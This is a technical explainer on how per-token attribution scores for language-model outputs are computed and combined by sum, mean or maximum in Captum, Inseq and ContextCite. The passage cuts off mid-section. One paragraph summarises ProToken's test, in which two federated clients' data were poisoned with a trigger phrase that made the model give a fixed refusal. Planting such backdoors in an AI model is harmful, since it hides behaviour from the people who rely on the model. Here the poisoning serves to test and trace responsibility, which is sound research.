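# Explaining a whole language model output from per-token attributions: aggregation and snowballing errors

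## How a language model writes a text and how one of its tokens is explained

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Chatbots and other text generators build an answer by repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text before predicting the next. Feature attribution techniques score each part of a model's input by how much it mattered to the output. Researchers designed most of these techniques for classifiers, which return one label for each input. A 300-token answer involves 300 predictions, each with its own list of scores, so explaining the whole answer requires combining the lists. The combined scores can mislead because the model's input includes the text it has already generated. A mistake in the second sentence can influence the next ten, and the scores for those ten may highlight the second sentence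 without showing what in the prompt led to the mistake.

### One token at a time

Most of what follows needs only a small example from *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026). The prompt is an instruction to translate "The dog is black." into French, and the model writes "Le chien est noir." We treat each French word as one token, although real models may split some of them, and ignore the full stop.

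At the first step, the model reads only the prompt. Its last layer returns a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The program then picks a token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or a random draw from the distribution. Suppose it picks "Le". At the second step, the model reads the prompt plus "Le" and predicts again. At the fourth step, it reads the prompt plus "Le chien est", and the program picks "noir". Models that work this way are called autoregressive.

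Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ for the tokens of the output, and $y_{<t}$ for the generated prefix, meaning the tokens the model has already written when it predicts $y_t$. The probability of the whole output, $y_{1:T}$ for short, is then a product with one factor per token:

$$p(y_{1:T} \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

This is only the chain rule of probability, so it holds exactly. If the four French words had probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, the sentence would have a probability of about 0.62. Products like this shrink fast (500 tokens at 0.9 each come to roughly $10^{-23}$), which is why people nearly always work with the sequence log-probability, where the product becomes a sum:

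$$\log p(y_{1:T} \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each generated token has two roles in these formulas. The model predicts "chien" in the second factor, and "chien" is then part of the input in the third and fourth, unlike a classifier's label, which never becomes part of its input. In ordinary generation, the model never goes back to replace "chien" with a better token.

### Scoring the inputs of one prediction

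Taken on its own, a single step of this process, such as predicting "noir", is an ordinary classification with the vocabulary as the set of labels, so any attribution method for classifiers applies to it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) calls the result a base attribution. It gives one score to every token before the target, whether the token came from the user or the model. Below, $u_1, \ldots, u_n$ are these tokens, $f$ is the number to explain (usually the logit or log-probability of "noir"), and $s_i$ is the score of token $u_i$.

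The most direct method is ablation. Take a token out, or swap it for a neutral stand-in, and see how far $f$ falls:

$$s_i = f(u) - f(u_{\setminus i})$$

Ablation needs no access to the model's weights, only one extra run per token. The result depends a good deal on the baseline, which is the text that replaces the token. Replacing "black" with "white" measures the effect of that colour, while replacing it with a padding token measures the effect of having a word there at all and also gives the model a sentence unlike those it normally reads. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, recommend natural substitutes for this reason. They also recommend replacing whole phrases rather than single tokens, because changing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast, FL" gives a Florida city that may not exist. Ablation can also underrate repeated information.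 If the prompt mentioned the colour twice, removing either mention would change little, and both would score near zero.

Gradient times input replaces the experiment with calculus. A model represents each token as a vector of numbers, its embedding $e_i$, and a single backward pass gives the rate at which $f$ changes with every embedding:

$$s_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}$$

This takes little compute, but it only measures the slope at the actual input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem using a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient method assigns $x$ an attribution of zero, even though the output rose from 0 to 1 only because $x$ moved from 0 to 2.

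Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline $b$ (for text, often all-zero embeddings) to the real input $e$:

$$s_i = (e_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(b + \alpha(e - b))}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy case the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the right answer. This is an instance of a general identity, completeness:

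$$\sum_i s_i = f(e) - f(b)$$

The scores add up to exactly the change in output between baseline and input. Sundararajan and colleagues also made uniqueness claims for the method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others have since found counterexamples, and they offer repaired versions of the claims.

In practice a program approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, so completeness has to be checked. Nguyen checked it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. As the input moves along the line, the router switches sub-networks, and each switch makes the output jump in a way the gradient doesn't capture. The median share of the change that the scores failed to account for was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. With the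 router's choices frozen, it fell steadily from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. Completeness holds for smooth functions, but some current architectures aren't smooth enough.

A separate worry concerns the line itself. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) examined the gradients at each step and found that near the baseline, where the input is almost blank, they are large and concentrated on the first few positions regardless of the text's content. These steps then dominate the total. In one example, a plain gradient traced the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia", but Integrated Gradients gave so much credit to the start of the sentence that "Columbia" no longer stood out.

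Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. Here the players are tokens, and $f(S)$ is the model's score when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present and baselines fill the other places:

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\ldots,n\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of token $i$ is the average change in $f$ when that token is added, taken over all orders in which the tokens can be added one by one. This handles the colour that appears twice, because each mention comes before the other in half of the orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) proposes these values, under the name SHAP, as the common measure that several older methods approximate. They also satisfy completeness, but completeness doesn't determine how the credit is divided. For the function $\min(x_1,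 x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller input, while Shapley values give each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. The number of runs needed to compute exact Shapley values doubles with every token and exceeds a billion for a prompt of 30 tokens, so practitioners sample random orders instead.

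A last group of methods reads the scores off the network's internals. Transformers, the standard architecture, compute attention weights that set how much each position draws on each earlier one, and the simplest score adds these weights over all layers $l$ and attention heads $h$:

$$s_i = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} A^{(l,h)}_{t,i}$$

Liu and colleagues warn that such scores can mislead, since a position may receive attention without changing the prediction. Layer-wise relevance propagation takes the logit of the target and passes it backwards through the network under a conservation rule: in every layer, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes it, the contributions sum to that logit. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) gives a compact form:

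$$R = e \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_e f$$

This is again gradient times input, entry by entry, but the tilde means that the backward pass uses altered rules at the attention, normalisation and other nonlinear layers. The method needs only one backward pass, but someone has to work out the rules for each architecture. *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the main obstacle to using the method widely.

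### The attribution table

Running any of these methods once for each generated token produces a stack of rows. The stack below, for the translation, uses illustrative numbers. Each row sums to 1 for convenience, and the columns leave out the instruction to translate.

| Predicted token | The | dog | is | black | Le | chien | est | noir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | | | |
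| chien | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | | | |
| est | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | | |
| noir | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | |

The four columns on the left form the prompt block, which is full because the model takes the entire prompt as input at every step. The four on the right form the block for generated tokens, which is strictly lower-triangular because a token can only receive credit for later tokens. Everything on and above its diagonal is therefore empty. In general, a prompt of $P$ tokens and an output of $T$ tokens give a matrix with $T$ rows, $P$ prompt columns and $T$ generated columns.

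In the bottom row, "Black" gets 0.30 because it supplies the colour. The three words of the generated prefix get 0.60 in total, which is reasonable because "Le chien est" makes it likely that an adjective comes next, and "chien" makes it masculine. "Dog" gets only 0.05, even though it is the reason "chien" is there and, through "chien", the reason the adjective is "noir" and not the feminine "noire". The bottom row cannot show this indirect influence. Part of it is two rows up, where "dog" gets 0.65 for "chien", and the rest is in the 0.20 that "chien" gets for "noir".

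The triangular right-hand block is small here, but it grows with the square of the output's length. With a prompt of 100 tokens and an output of 1,000, the prompt block has 100,000 entries and the triangular block has 499,500.

### Changing the prompt and testing the scores

Suppose an experimenter changes the prompt to "The cow is black." They can measure the effect by rescoring, which keeps the original output and computes its probability under the new prompt. "Le" and "chien" become very unlikely, but "noir" should keep most of its probability because "Le chien est" still comes immediately before it. They can also use regeneration, in which the model writes a new output. A competent model would write "La vache est noire", so the last word changes as well. Rescoring captures the prompt's direct effect on each word, with the output before that word held fixed. Regeneration lets that earlier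 output change too, so it captures the total effect.

Rescoring is popular because it is more practical than regeneration. A transformer can score a whole existing output in a single run, while regeneration goes token by token, may involve random sampling, and leaves the experimenter with two different texts to compare.

Most tests of whether attribution scores are any good rely on rescoring. The usual ones go back to Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, who worked on image classifiers. Their deletion test removes the parts of the input in order of score, highest first, and tracks the probability of the original prediction. If the scores are right the probability collapses early, and the area under the curve is small:

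$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 p(k)\, dk$$

Here $p(k)$ is the probability after a fraction $k$ of the input has been removed. Take a prompt of four tokens and set the starting probability to 1. An ordering that lowers it to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 has an area of about 0.24. One that lowers it to 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0 has an area of about 0.63, which is worse. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets an area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross as meaning that roughly 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier stops recognizing the bird. The insertion test instead starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the highest-scoring parts first, so a large area is good.

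RISE was originally the name of an attribution method, but work on language models often uses it for the deletion score. Walker and Ewetz, for instance, replace the sentences of a prompt one after another with end-of-sequence markers, rescore the original output each time, and report the area under the resulting curve as RISE, where lower is better. Because the output stays fixed, this kind of test can't detect changes that would appear only if the model generated a new answer.

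The filler matters here as well. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that uncovering an oval patch on a plain background could make a classifier predict a balloon, so they used blurred images as filler for insertion tests and flat colour for deletion tests. Liu and colleagues ran a related test on language models, deleting the top 5, 10 and 20% of tokens and recording the drop in the target's log-probability (more negative is better). On German-to-English translation with Gemma-3 4B and zero vectors as filler, Integrated Gradients came first at −1.34, while their own Temperature Scope, a gradient method that tracks the model's confidence, scored −0.99. With padding tokens as filler, Temperature Scope did better, at −0.48 against −0.42 for Integrated Gradients. A ranking that depends on the filler is weak evidence about which method is best. Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected to deletion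 tests in 2017 because a drop in the score may come from the strangeness of the damaged input.

Still, the deletion and insertion tests measure something that completeness does not. On the mixture-of-experts model where the scores failed to add up, Nguyen found that ranking by those scores beat random orderings for 91% of target tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. The size of the accounting gap was a poor guide to how well a ranking did.

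All of this concerns single rows, or assumes that someone has already reduced the table to one score per prompt token. That step leaves two questions open. The first is how to combine many rows into one explanation, whether by sum, mean, maximum or a more sophisticated method. The second is what to do with the credit in the triangle, which belongs to the model's own words. This second question matters more as answers get longer. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) recomputed attributions at each generated position and found that early tokens depend strongly on the prompt, while later ones depend increasingly on what the model has already written.

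## Sum, mean and maximum: how Captum and Inseq combine token scores

Captum and Inseq are open-source Python libraries that combine these scores in different ways. Captum, from Meta, works with many kinds of models built with PyTorch, and added functions for language models in version 0.7. Inseq, from researchers in Groningen, Amsterdam and Berlin, handles only models that generate sequences, and takes most of its attribution methods from Captum. Captum adds up the rows of the attribution table, while Inseq normally leaves them separate. When a user asks Inseq to merge some of the rows, it keeps the score with the largest absolute value.

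### Captum: a score for the output and a table beside it

Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* page describes one class for perturbation methods, such as ablation and Shapley values, and another for gradient methods. Both classes return a sequence attribution, which has one score per prompt token for the whole output. They usually also return a token attribution, which is the prompt block of the attribution table. In Captum's tutorial, an 18-token prompt about a lawyer called Dave and a 15-token continuation about his hobbies give 18 sequence scores and a table of 15 rows by 18 columns.

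For every altered version of the prompt, the perturbation class rescores the original output by feeding it to the model one token at a time and recording each token's log-probability. Captum's source code then adds up these $T$ numbers, puts the total in front of them, and passes all $T+1$ to the attribution method. Ablating "Palm Coast" once therefore gives the fall in log-probability for the whole output and for each of its tokens. A newer option scores the output in a single pass, which is faster but can give slightly different logits.

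Users can supply the output they want explained. If they don't, the model generates one by greedy decoding and stops after 25 new tokens, so the default settings explain only the opening of a long answer.

For two of the perturbation methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, Captum returns sequence scores but no table, so anyone who wants to know which words of the answer a prompt token affected needs another method. LIME switches parts of the prompt on and off at random, records the model's score each time, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one whose coefficients serve as the attribution scores. Kernel SHAP is a version of LIME with settings that make the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

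The perturbation class explains log-probabilities by default, but the user can choose probabilities instead. The program then exponentiates all $T+1$ numbers, so the first becomes the product of the token probabilities. With this option, the token scores in the table generally no longer add up to the sequence scores, as a later example shows.

To build the sequence scores from the table, Captum's gradient class runs the chosen method once per generated token, drops the columns for the generated prefix (the triangular block), sums over the embedding dimensions to get one number per prompt token, and then adds the rows together. It accepts only log-probabilities. The tutorial mentions Integrated Gradients as the only supported method, but the source code also accepts gradient times activation and a gradient-based approximation of SHAP.

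### Inseq: merging at several levels

Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, call aggregation "a fundamental but often overlooked step", and their example shows why it comes up before anyone thinks about whole outputs. A tokenizer may split the word "Explanation" into "Expl" and "anation", and a gradient method gives each piece one score per embedding dimension, often thousands of them. A user who wants one number for the word has to merge twice, and merging over the generated tokens comes on top of that. Inseq lets users chain these operations, with a choice of mean, maximum, minimum, sum, product, largest absolute value and vector norm. Its defaults depend on what it is merging:

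| What Inseq merges | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Embedding dimensions of a token (gradient methods) | L2 norm |
| Layers and heads (attention weights) | Mean |
| Pieces of a word | Largest absolute value, keeping its sign |
| A span of input or output tokens | Largest absolute value, keeping its sign |
| Probabilities of the output tokens in a span | Product |
| Entropies or KL divergences of the output tokens in a span | Sum |

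The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares, so it discards signs. If a token's embedding had two dimensions with contributions of 3 and −4, Captum's sum would be −1 and Inseq's L2 norm would be 5. The documentation for Inseq's basic aggregator lists both the mean and the sum as the default. The code sets the mean, and Inseq's class for gradient results overrides it with the L2 norm.

To merge the scores of generated tokens in Inseq, a user specifies a span of the output, such as a sentence. For each input token, Inseq then keeps the score in that span that is farthest from zero, so 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1 become −0.7. If the user specifies no span, the scores remain a table with a row for each generated token and a column for each input token.

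The last two rows of the defaults cover numbers that describe a generation step rather than an input token. Inseq's *aggregation functions* file (2023) multiplies probabilities, as the chain rule requires. It also multiplies differences in probability between two candidate words, which is harder to justify. For example, if one phrase has token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and its rival has 0.3 and 0.5, the product of the differences is 0.05, but the probabilities of the two phrases differ by 0.33.

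Two further settings affect how much weight each generated token gets. For gradients and attention, Inseq by default divides each generated token's scores by their norm, which puts all the tokens on the same scale. It doesn't do this for occlusion, a form of ablation. Users can also multiply each generated token's scores by that token's probability, which gives less weight to low-probability tokens.

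For encoder-decoder models, which read the source text in a separate part of the network, Inseq can also score the generated prefix. This option, described in Inseq's *Attribution Methods*, is off by default, but Sarti and colleagues recommend turning it on in most cases. In decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, the prompt and prefix form one sequence, and Inseq keeps their scores in one matrix.

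In one of their examples, the sum and the maximum rank the source words differently. The translation model M2M-100 turned "The teacher loses her job" into "De leraar verliest zijn baan", where "zijn" means "his". Summing each English word's published scores over the five Dutch words puts "her" first with 0.62, followed by "job" (0.60) and "loses" (0.59). Taking the maximum puts "loses" first with 0.25, followed by "job" (0.24) and "her" (0.21).

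Neither ranking explains the wrong pronoun. For "zijn", the English word "teacher" scored 0.03, while "leraar", a male teacher, scored 0.13. When the researchers replaced "leraar" in the output with the gender-neutral "leerkracht", the probability of the feminine pronoun "haar" rose by 0.20. This suggests that part of the mistake came from a word the model had just written, which has no column in the prompt block.

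### When adding the rows is exact

For some methods, the sum of the rows has a precise meaning. Write $f_t(x) = \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the log-probability of one output token, treated as a function of the prompt $x$ with the output fixed. The sequence log-probability is $F = f_1 + \cdots + f_T$. Write $A_i(f)$ for the score that a method gives prompt token $i$ when it explains $f$. The method is linear if

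$$A_i(\alpha f + \beta g) = \alpha A_i(f) + \beta A_i(g)$$

for any two functions $f$ and $g$ and any constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Applying this repeatedly to the $T$ terms of $F$ gives

$$A_i(F) = A_i\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t\Big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_i(f_t)$$

The left side is the attribution of the whole output, and the right side is a column total of the attribution table. It remains to check which methods are linear. For single ablation it is simple arithmetic:

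$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[f_t(x) - f_t(x_{\setminus i})\big] = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$$

Gradient times input is linear in $f$ because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Integrated Gradients averages such derivatives along a path and multiplies by a distance that doesn't depend on $f$, so it is linear too. Shapley values are also linear, because each is a weighted sum of differences in $f$ and the weights depend only on the number of tokens present. Miglani and colleagues list linearity among the properties of Shapley values.

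The baseline has to be the same in every row. If "black" were replaced with "white" when explaining "chien" but with a padding token when explaining "noir", both scores would be valid, but their sum wouldn't be the effect of any single change to the prompt. For the same reason, sampled Shapley values add up exactly only if every row uses the same random orders. Captum's perturbation class satisfies this automatically because it computes the total and the token scores from the same run of each altered prompt.

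Integrated Gradients stays linear even when its integral is approximated poorly. If a program uses 20 steps, the column totals still match the 20-step attribution of $F$ exactly, but both can be poor estimates. Completeness may fail badly, as it did on Nguyen's mixture-of-experts model, and the errors in the individual rows then carry over into the total.

A program can either keep the generated prefix intact while it alters the prompt, as Captum's perturbation class does, or replace both with a baseline. Linearity permits either choice, and column totals are exact in both cases. But the first explains a function of the prompt alone, and the second explains a function of the prompt and the text the model wrote, so the same prompt token can get different scores.

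Even when the sum is exact, it also leaves out indirect influence. In the earlier translation table, the column for "dog" adds up to 1.20, the highest total in the prompt, but this excludes the influence of "dog" on "noir" through "chien".

### Scores that do not add up

With Captum's probability option, the token scores need not add up to the sequence score. Suppose an output has two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, and removing a prompt word halves both. The token scores are 0.40 and 0.45, which add up to 0.85, but the probability of the output falls from 0.72 to 0.18, so the sequence score is 0.54. With log-probabilities, each token loses 0.69 and the output loses 1.39, so the token scores do add up to the sequence score, apart from rounding.

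The gap grows with the length of the output. In the earlier example of 500 tokens at 0.9 each, the output's probability starts at $10^{-23}$, so removing a prompt word can't lower it by more than that, while single tokens may have scores of 0.3 or 0.4. At 1,000 such tokens, the probability is too small for the 32-bit numbers in which Captum stores its scores. If every altered prompt makes the output even less likely, all the sequence scores are stored as zero.

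Gradients are somewhat better in this respect. The gradient of the sequence probability $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, so both rank the prompt tokens identically. Summing the gradients of the separate token probabilities gives a different result, because it weights each output token's row by the probability the model gave that token.

With a linear attribution method, the logit attributions for each output token add up to an explanation of the sum of the logits, which differs from the log-probability of the output. Each token's log-probability is its logit minus a normalising term that depends on the whole vocabulary. If a prompt word raised every logit by 2, it would change no probability but still receive credit at every step.

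Attention weights do not measure changes in an output, so they do not add up to a sequence score. One head's weights at each step sum to 1 by construction, so over 300 steps they total 300, however probable the output is. Summing the weights for one position across steps gives the total attention that position received.

Divergences measure how much the whole next-token distribution changes when a word disappears from the prompt, whichever token the model went on to write. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$, or KL divergence, there is a chain rule that resembles additivity:

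$$D\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x_{\setminus i})\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[D_t(y_{<t})\big]$$

Here $D_t(y_{<t})$ is the divergence between the two next-token distributions after the prefix $y_{<t}$, for outputs of a fixed length. The expectation is over all prefixes the model might have written. An attribution table covers only the prefix it did write, so its column total is a single-sample estimate. That total can be negative, since removing a prompt word can easily make the actual output more likely, even though the expected divergence is never negative.

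With sparse surrogates, token scores may not add up to the whole-output score for a different reason. Some versions of LIME fit the linear model with a lasso penalty, which pushes small coefficients to exactly zero. ContextCite, covered in the next section, uses the same penalty for whole outputs. In the simplest setting, the penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each coefficient and stops at zero. With a penalty of 0.1, a prompt sentence with an unpenalised effect of 0.08 on each of two output tokens scores zero for both. A fit to the whole output starts from the combined effect of 0.16 and gives 0.06. Ordinary least squares doesn't have this problem, because its coefficients are linear in the scores it fits. Kernel SHAP with a plain weighted fit could therefore have an additive table, though Captum doesn't provide one.

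Inseq's default for gradients also breaks additivity, because it takes the L2 norm over the embedding dimensions, and the norm of a sum can be smaller than the sum of the norms. If a token contributes (3, −4) to one output word and (−3, 4) to the next, the norms add up to 10, but the contributions cancel in the sequence log-probability. To get an exact sum, a user has to choose log-probability as the quantity to explain, sum over the embedding dimensions and switch off normalisation.

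### What each rule rewards

The rules already diverge on a table with three prompt tokens and four output tokens. Suppose the entries are ablation scores, measured in log-probability:

| Output token | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **2.2** | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| **Mean** | **0.55** | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| **Maximum** | 1.2 | 0.3 | **2.0** |
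| **Mean of normalised rows** | 0.33 | **0.51** | 0.16 |

The sum ranks *a* first because removing it would lower this output's probability the most, to 11% of its original value. Removing *c* would lower it to 14%, and removing *b* to 50%. *a* is the right answer if the question is which part of the prompt this exact text depended on most.

The mean divides every total by four, so it ranks the prompt tokens in the same order as the sum. It matters when one compares outputs of different lengths. A prompt token with a total of 2.2 over four output tokens has a mean of 0.55, and one with a total of 11 over 100 has a mean of 0.11. The second has more total influence on its output but less per token. Like the sum, the mean has an exact interpretation for linear methods, as the attribution of the average log-probability per token. However, a formulaic closing paragraph lowers a prompt token's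 mean even if the token's influence on the rest of the answer hasn't changed.

Taking the maximum picks out *c*, which mattered for a single word. This is useful when that word is a name, a dose or the "not" in a sentence, because an investigator may care about it more than everything around it. But the maxima don't sum to the total of all the scores. The three here sum to 3.5, while the whole table sums to 4.9. If an answer is split into paragraphs, the maxima for each paragraph also have no fixed relation to the overall total.

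The maximum is also sensitive to noise. Suppose a table covers 100 prompt tokens and 100 output tokens, and every entry contains independent random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The largest of these 10,000 errors will typically be around $3.9\sigma$, so a single real effect of $6\sigma$ stands out under the maximum. Summing each prompt token's scores raises the standard deviation of the error to $10\sigma$, and the largest error among the 100 totals is around $25\sigma$, so the same effect is too small to detect. If a token instead adds $0.5\sigma$ to its score for every output token, its total of $50\sigma$ is clear, but the maximum will probably miss it. These figures assume independent errors, which are unlikely in real tables. With the maximum, longer outputs also raise the score of a token that has no influence, because it has more chances to produce a large error.

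Normalising the rows gives every output token equal weight. Token *b* gets a 100% share in two of the four rows because it is the only prompt token with any influence on the last two words. That influence is small, since its score in each row is only 0.3 and removing it lowers the probability of each word by about 26%. Inflating weak scores in this way could be a serious problem in long answers, where later tokens depend increasingly on the text already written and the prompt's scores in those rows may be close to noise.

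Counting the generated prefix in the normalisation can reorder the prompt tokens, even though the prefix doesn't appear in the final ranking. Suppose the prefix had a score of 2.7 in each of the last two rows. Token *b* would then get 10% of each vote, its average would drop from 0.51 to 0.06, and *a* would be first again.

All the entries so far were positive or zero. Real scores are often a mix of positive and negative, as in Miglani and colleagues' example with the prompt about Dave. They computed Shapley values for five parts of the prompt and three words of the continuation. They describe the values as effects on probability, but one exceeds 1, so they must be on a logarithmic scale. The first three columns below are their values, rounded, and the other three are calculated from those.

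| Part of the prompt | golfing | hiking | cooking | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 2.23 | 1.08 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 | 1.32 | 0.61 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 | 0.54 | −0.26 |

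"Palm Coast" has the largest effect on both golf and hiking, yet its sum is close to zero because it makes golf more likely and hiking less likely. The sum correctly describes its effect on the joint log-probability of the three words, but a reader could easily conclude that the model ignored the city. With absolute values, "Palm Coast" comes first and "lawyer" drops from first to fourth, but the 2.23 no longer shows which hobbies the city made more likely. Inseq's rule keeps a sign, but only from one word, so "His" gets −0.26 because of cooking, and its positive effect on golf disappears.

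The signs of the scores can also cause problems in normalisation. The five scores for "cooking" add up to −1.30. Dividing by that total would change the score for "Dave" from −0.45 to +0.35, so a token that counts against "cooking" would appear to support it. Dividing by the sum of absolute values avoids this.

The ranking changes easily, so it seems best to keep the table whenever the sum and the maximum disagree. A single column can't show whether a score of 2 came from one decisive word or from 20 small effects.

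### What published work uses

*ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses the sum for a related problem. When several organisations train a shared language model on private data (federated learning), it estimates which of them was responsible for a given response. It scores each organisation (client) at every generated token, adds up the scores over the response and applies a softmax. The researchers argue for adding because the differences at single tokens are often modest and become clear only over the whole response.

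ProToken created test cases with a known right answer by planting a trigger phrase in the data of two out of six clients and training the model to answer it with a fixed refusal. Across four models and four subject areas, the method picked one of the two poisoned clients in 98.62% of cases on average. This test is favourable to the sum because the whole refusal comes from the poisoned data, so every token can add evidence in the same direction. Taking the mean instead of the sum would have picked the same client.

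The softmax may make the results look more certain than they are. If one client leads another by 0.1 per token, the odds between them are about 7 to 1 after 20 tokens and 22,000 to 1 after 100. The near-zero probabilities that Gill and colleagues report for innocent clients therefore partly reflect the response's length.

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, use the mean. They explain responses from Google's Gemma 3 with AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention, and average each prompt token's score over up to 100 output tokens. For a prompt about a recipe, "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" had the highest averages. They also measure how much one prompt token changes another's score, using Shapley values computed on the attribution scores. Because Shapley values are linear, averaging these effects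 over the output tokens gives the same result as computing them for the averaged scores, provided the output stays fixed. They describe their language-model results as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts and say that a rigorous comparison of methods would also need faithfulness tests.

Another approach is to choose which output tokens to explain before combining any scores. PECoRe, introduced by Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, compares the model's predictions with and without the surrounding context, keeping the generated prefix fixed, and selects the output tokens whose predictions change markedly. It then compares each selected token with the one the model would have predicted without the context, and traces the difference to particular context words. MIRAGE, from Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024)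 in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applies the same two steps to answers based on retrieved documents, to link statements to the documents they relied on.

Selection would fix the problem with normalised rows in the small table. The row totals are 1.2, 3.1, 0.3 and 0.3, so a cutoff of 1 keeps only the first two. Averaging their normalised scores gives 0.66 for *a*, 0.32 for *c* and 0.02 for *b*. However, the explanation now depends on the choice of cutoff, and selection can miss indirect effects of the context. If a document leads the model to name the wrong city in its first sentence, the following sentences may be easy to predict from that name with or without the document. PECoRe would then skip them as independent of the context, although the model wrote them because of the document.

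Neither Gill and colleagues nor Baniecki and colleagues set out to compare the sum, the mean and the maximum on the same outputs, so the choice between them rests mainly on what each one computes. A fair comparison would be hard to design. A deletion test that tracks the probability of the whole output favours the sum almost by definition, because for ablation scores a token's column total equals the fall in log-probability when that token is removed. A test that asks which prompt token mattered most for one critical word favours the maximum.

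## ContextCite and MExGen: one score for the whole output

An attribution method that explains a single number for the whole output has no rows to combine. Captum's perturbation methods already explain such a number, the sequence log-probability. ContextCite, AT2 and MExGen apply the idea to long prompts, such as a question with a Wikipedia article, where testing every token separately would take too many runs. ContextCite and AT2 remove part of the prompt and measure how probable the original output remains. Most versions of MExGen instead have the model write a new output and compare it with the original. The two procedures can give very different results when an early word of the output determines what comes later.

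### ContextCite: random ablations and a sparse linear model

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) looks for the passages that caused a model to make a claim, whereas many systems cite passages that support the claim. If a model misreads a sentence in an article and writes something false, that sentence caused the claim even though nothing in the article supports it. A sentence can also support a claim but score near zero, because the model had learned the fact in training and didn't need the article.

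The method splits the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences, and runs the model on random subsets of them. A vector $v$ of zeros and ones describes each subset, and the program deletes source $i$ wherever $v_i = 0$. Every source has an independent 50% chance of deletion, so a typical run removes about half of the context. The program then rescores the original response $R$:

$$f(v) = p(R \mid C_v, Q)$$

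Here $C_v$ is the context that remains and $Q$ is the user's question. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which is awkward for a linear model, so ContextCite uses the log-odds as its target:

$$g(v) = \log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}$$

For a long response, $f(v)$ is tiny, so the log-odds nearly equal the sequence log-probability. They differ for short statements to which the model assigns a probability close to 1. A fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.94 lowers the log-probability by 0.01 but the log-odds by 0.19. The log-odds of a response are not the sum of the log-odds of its parts, so scores for separate statements generally don't add up to the scores for the full response.

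The last step fits a linear surrogate, a simple formula that stands in for the language model:

$$\hat{g}(v) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

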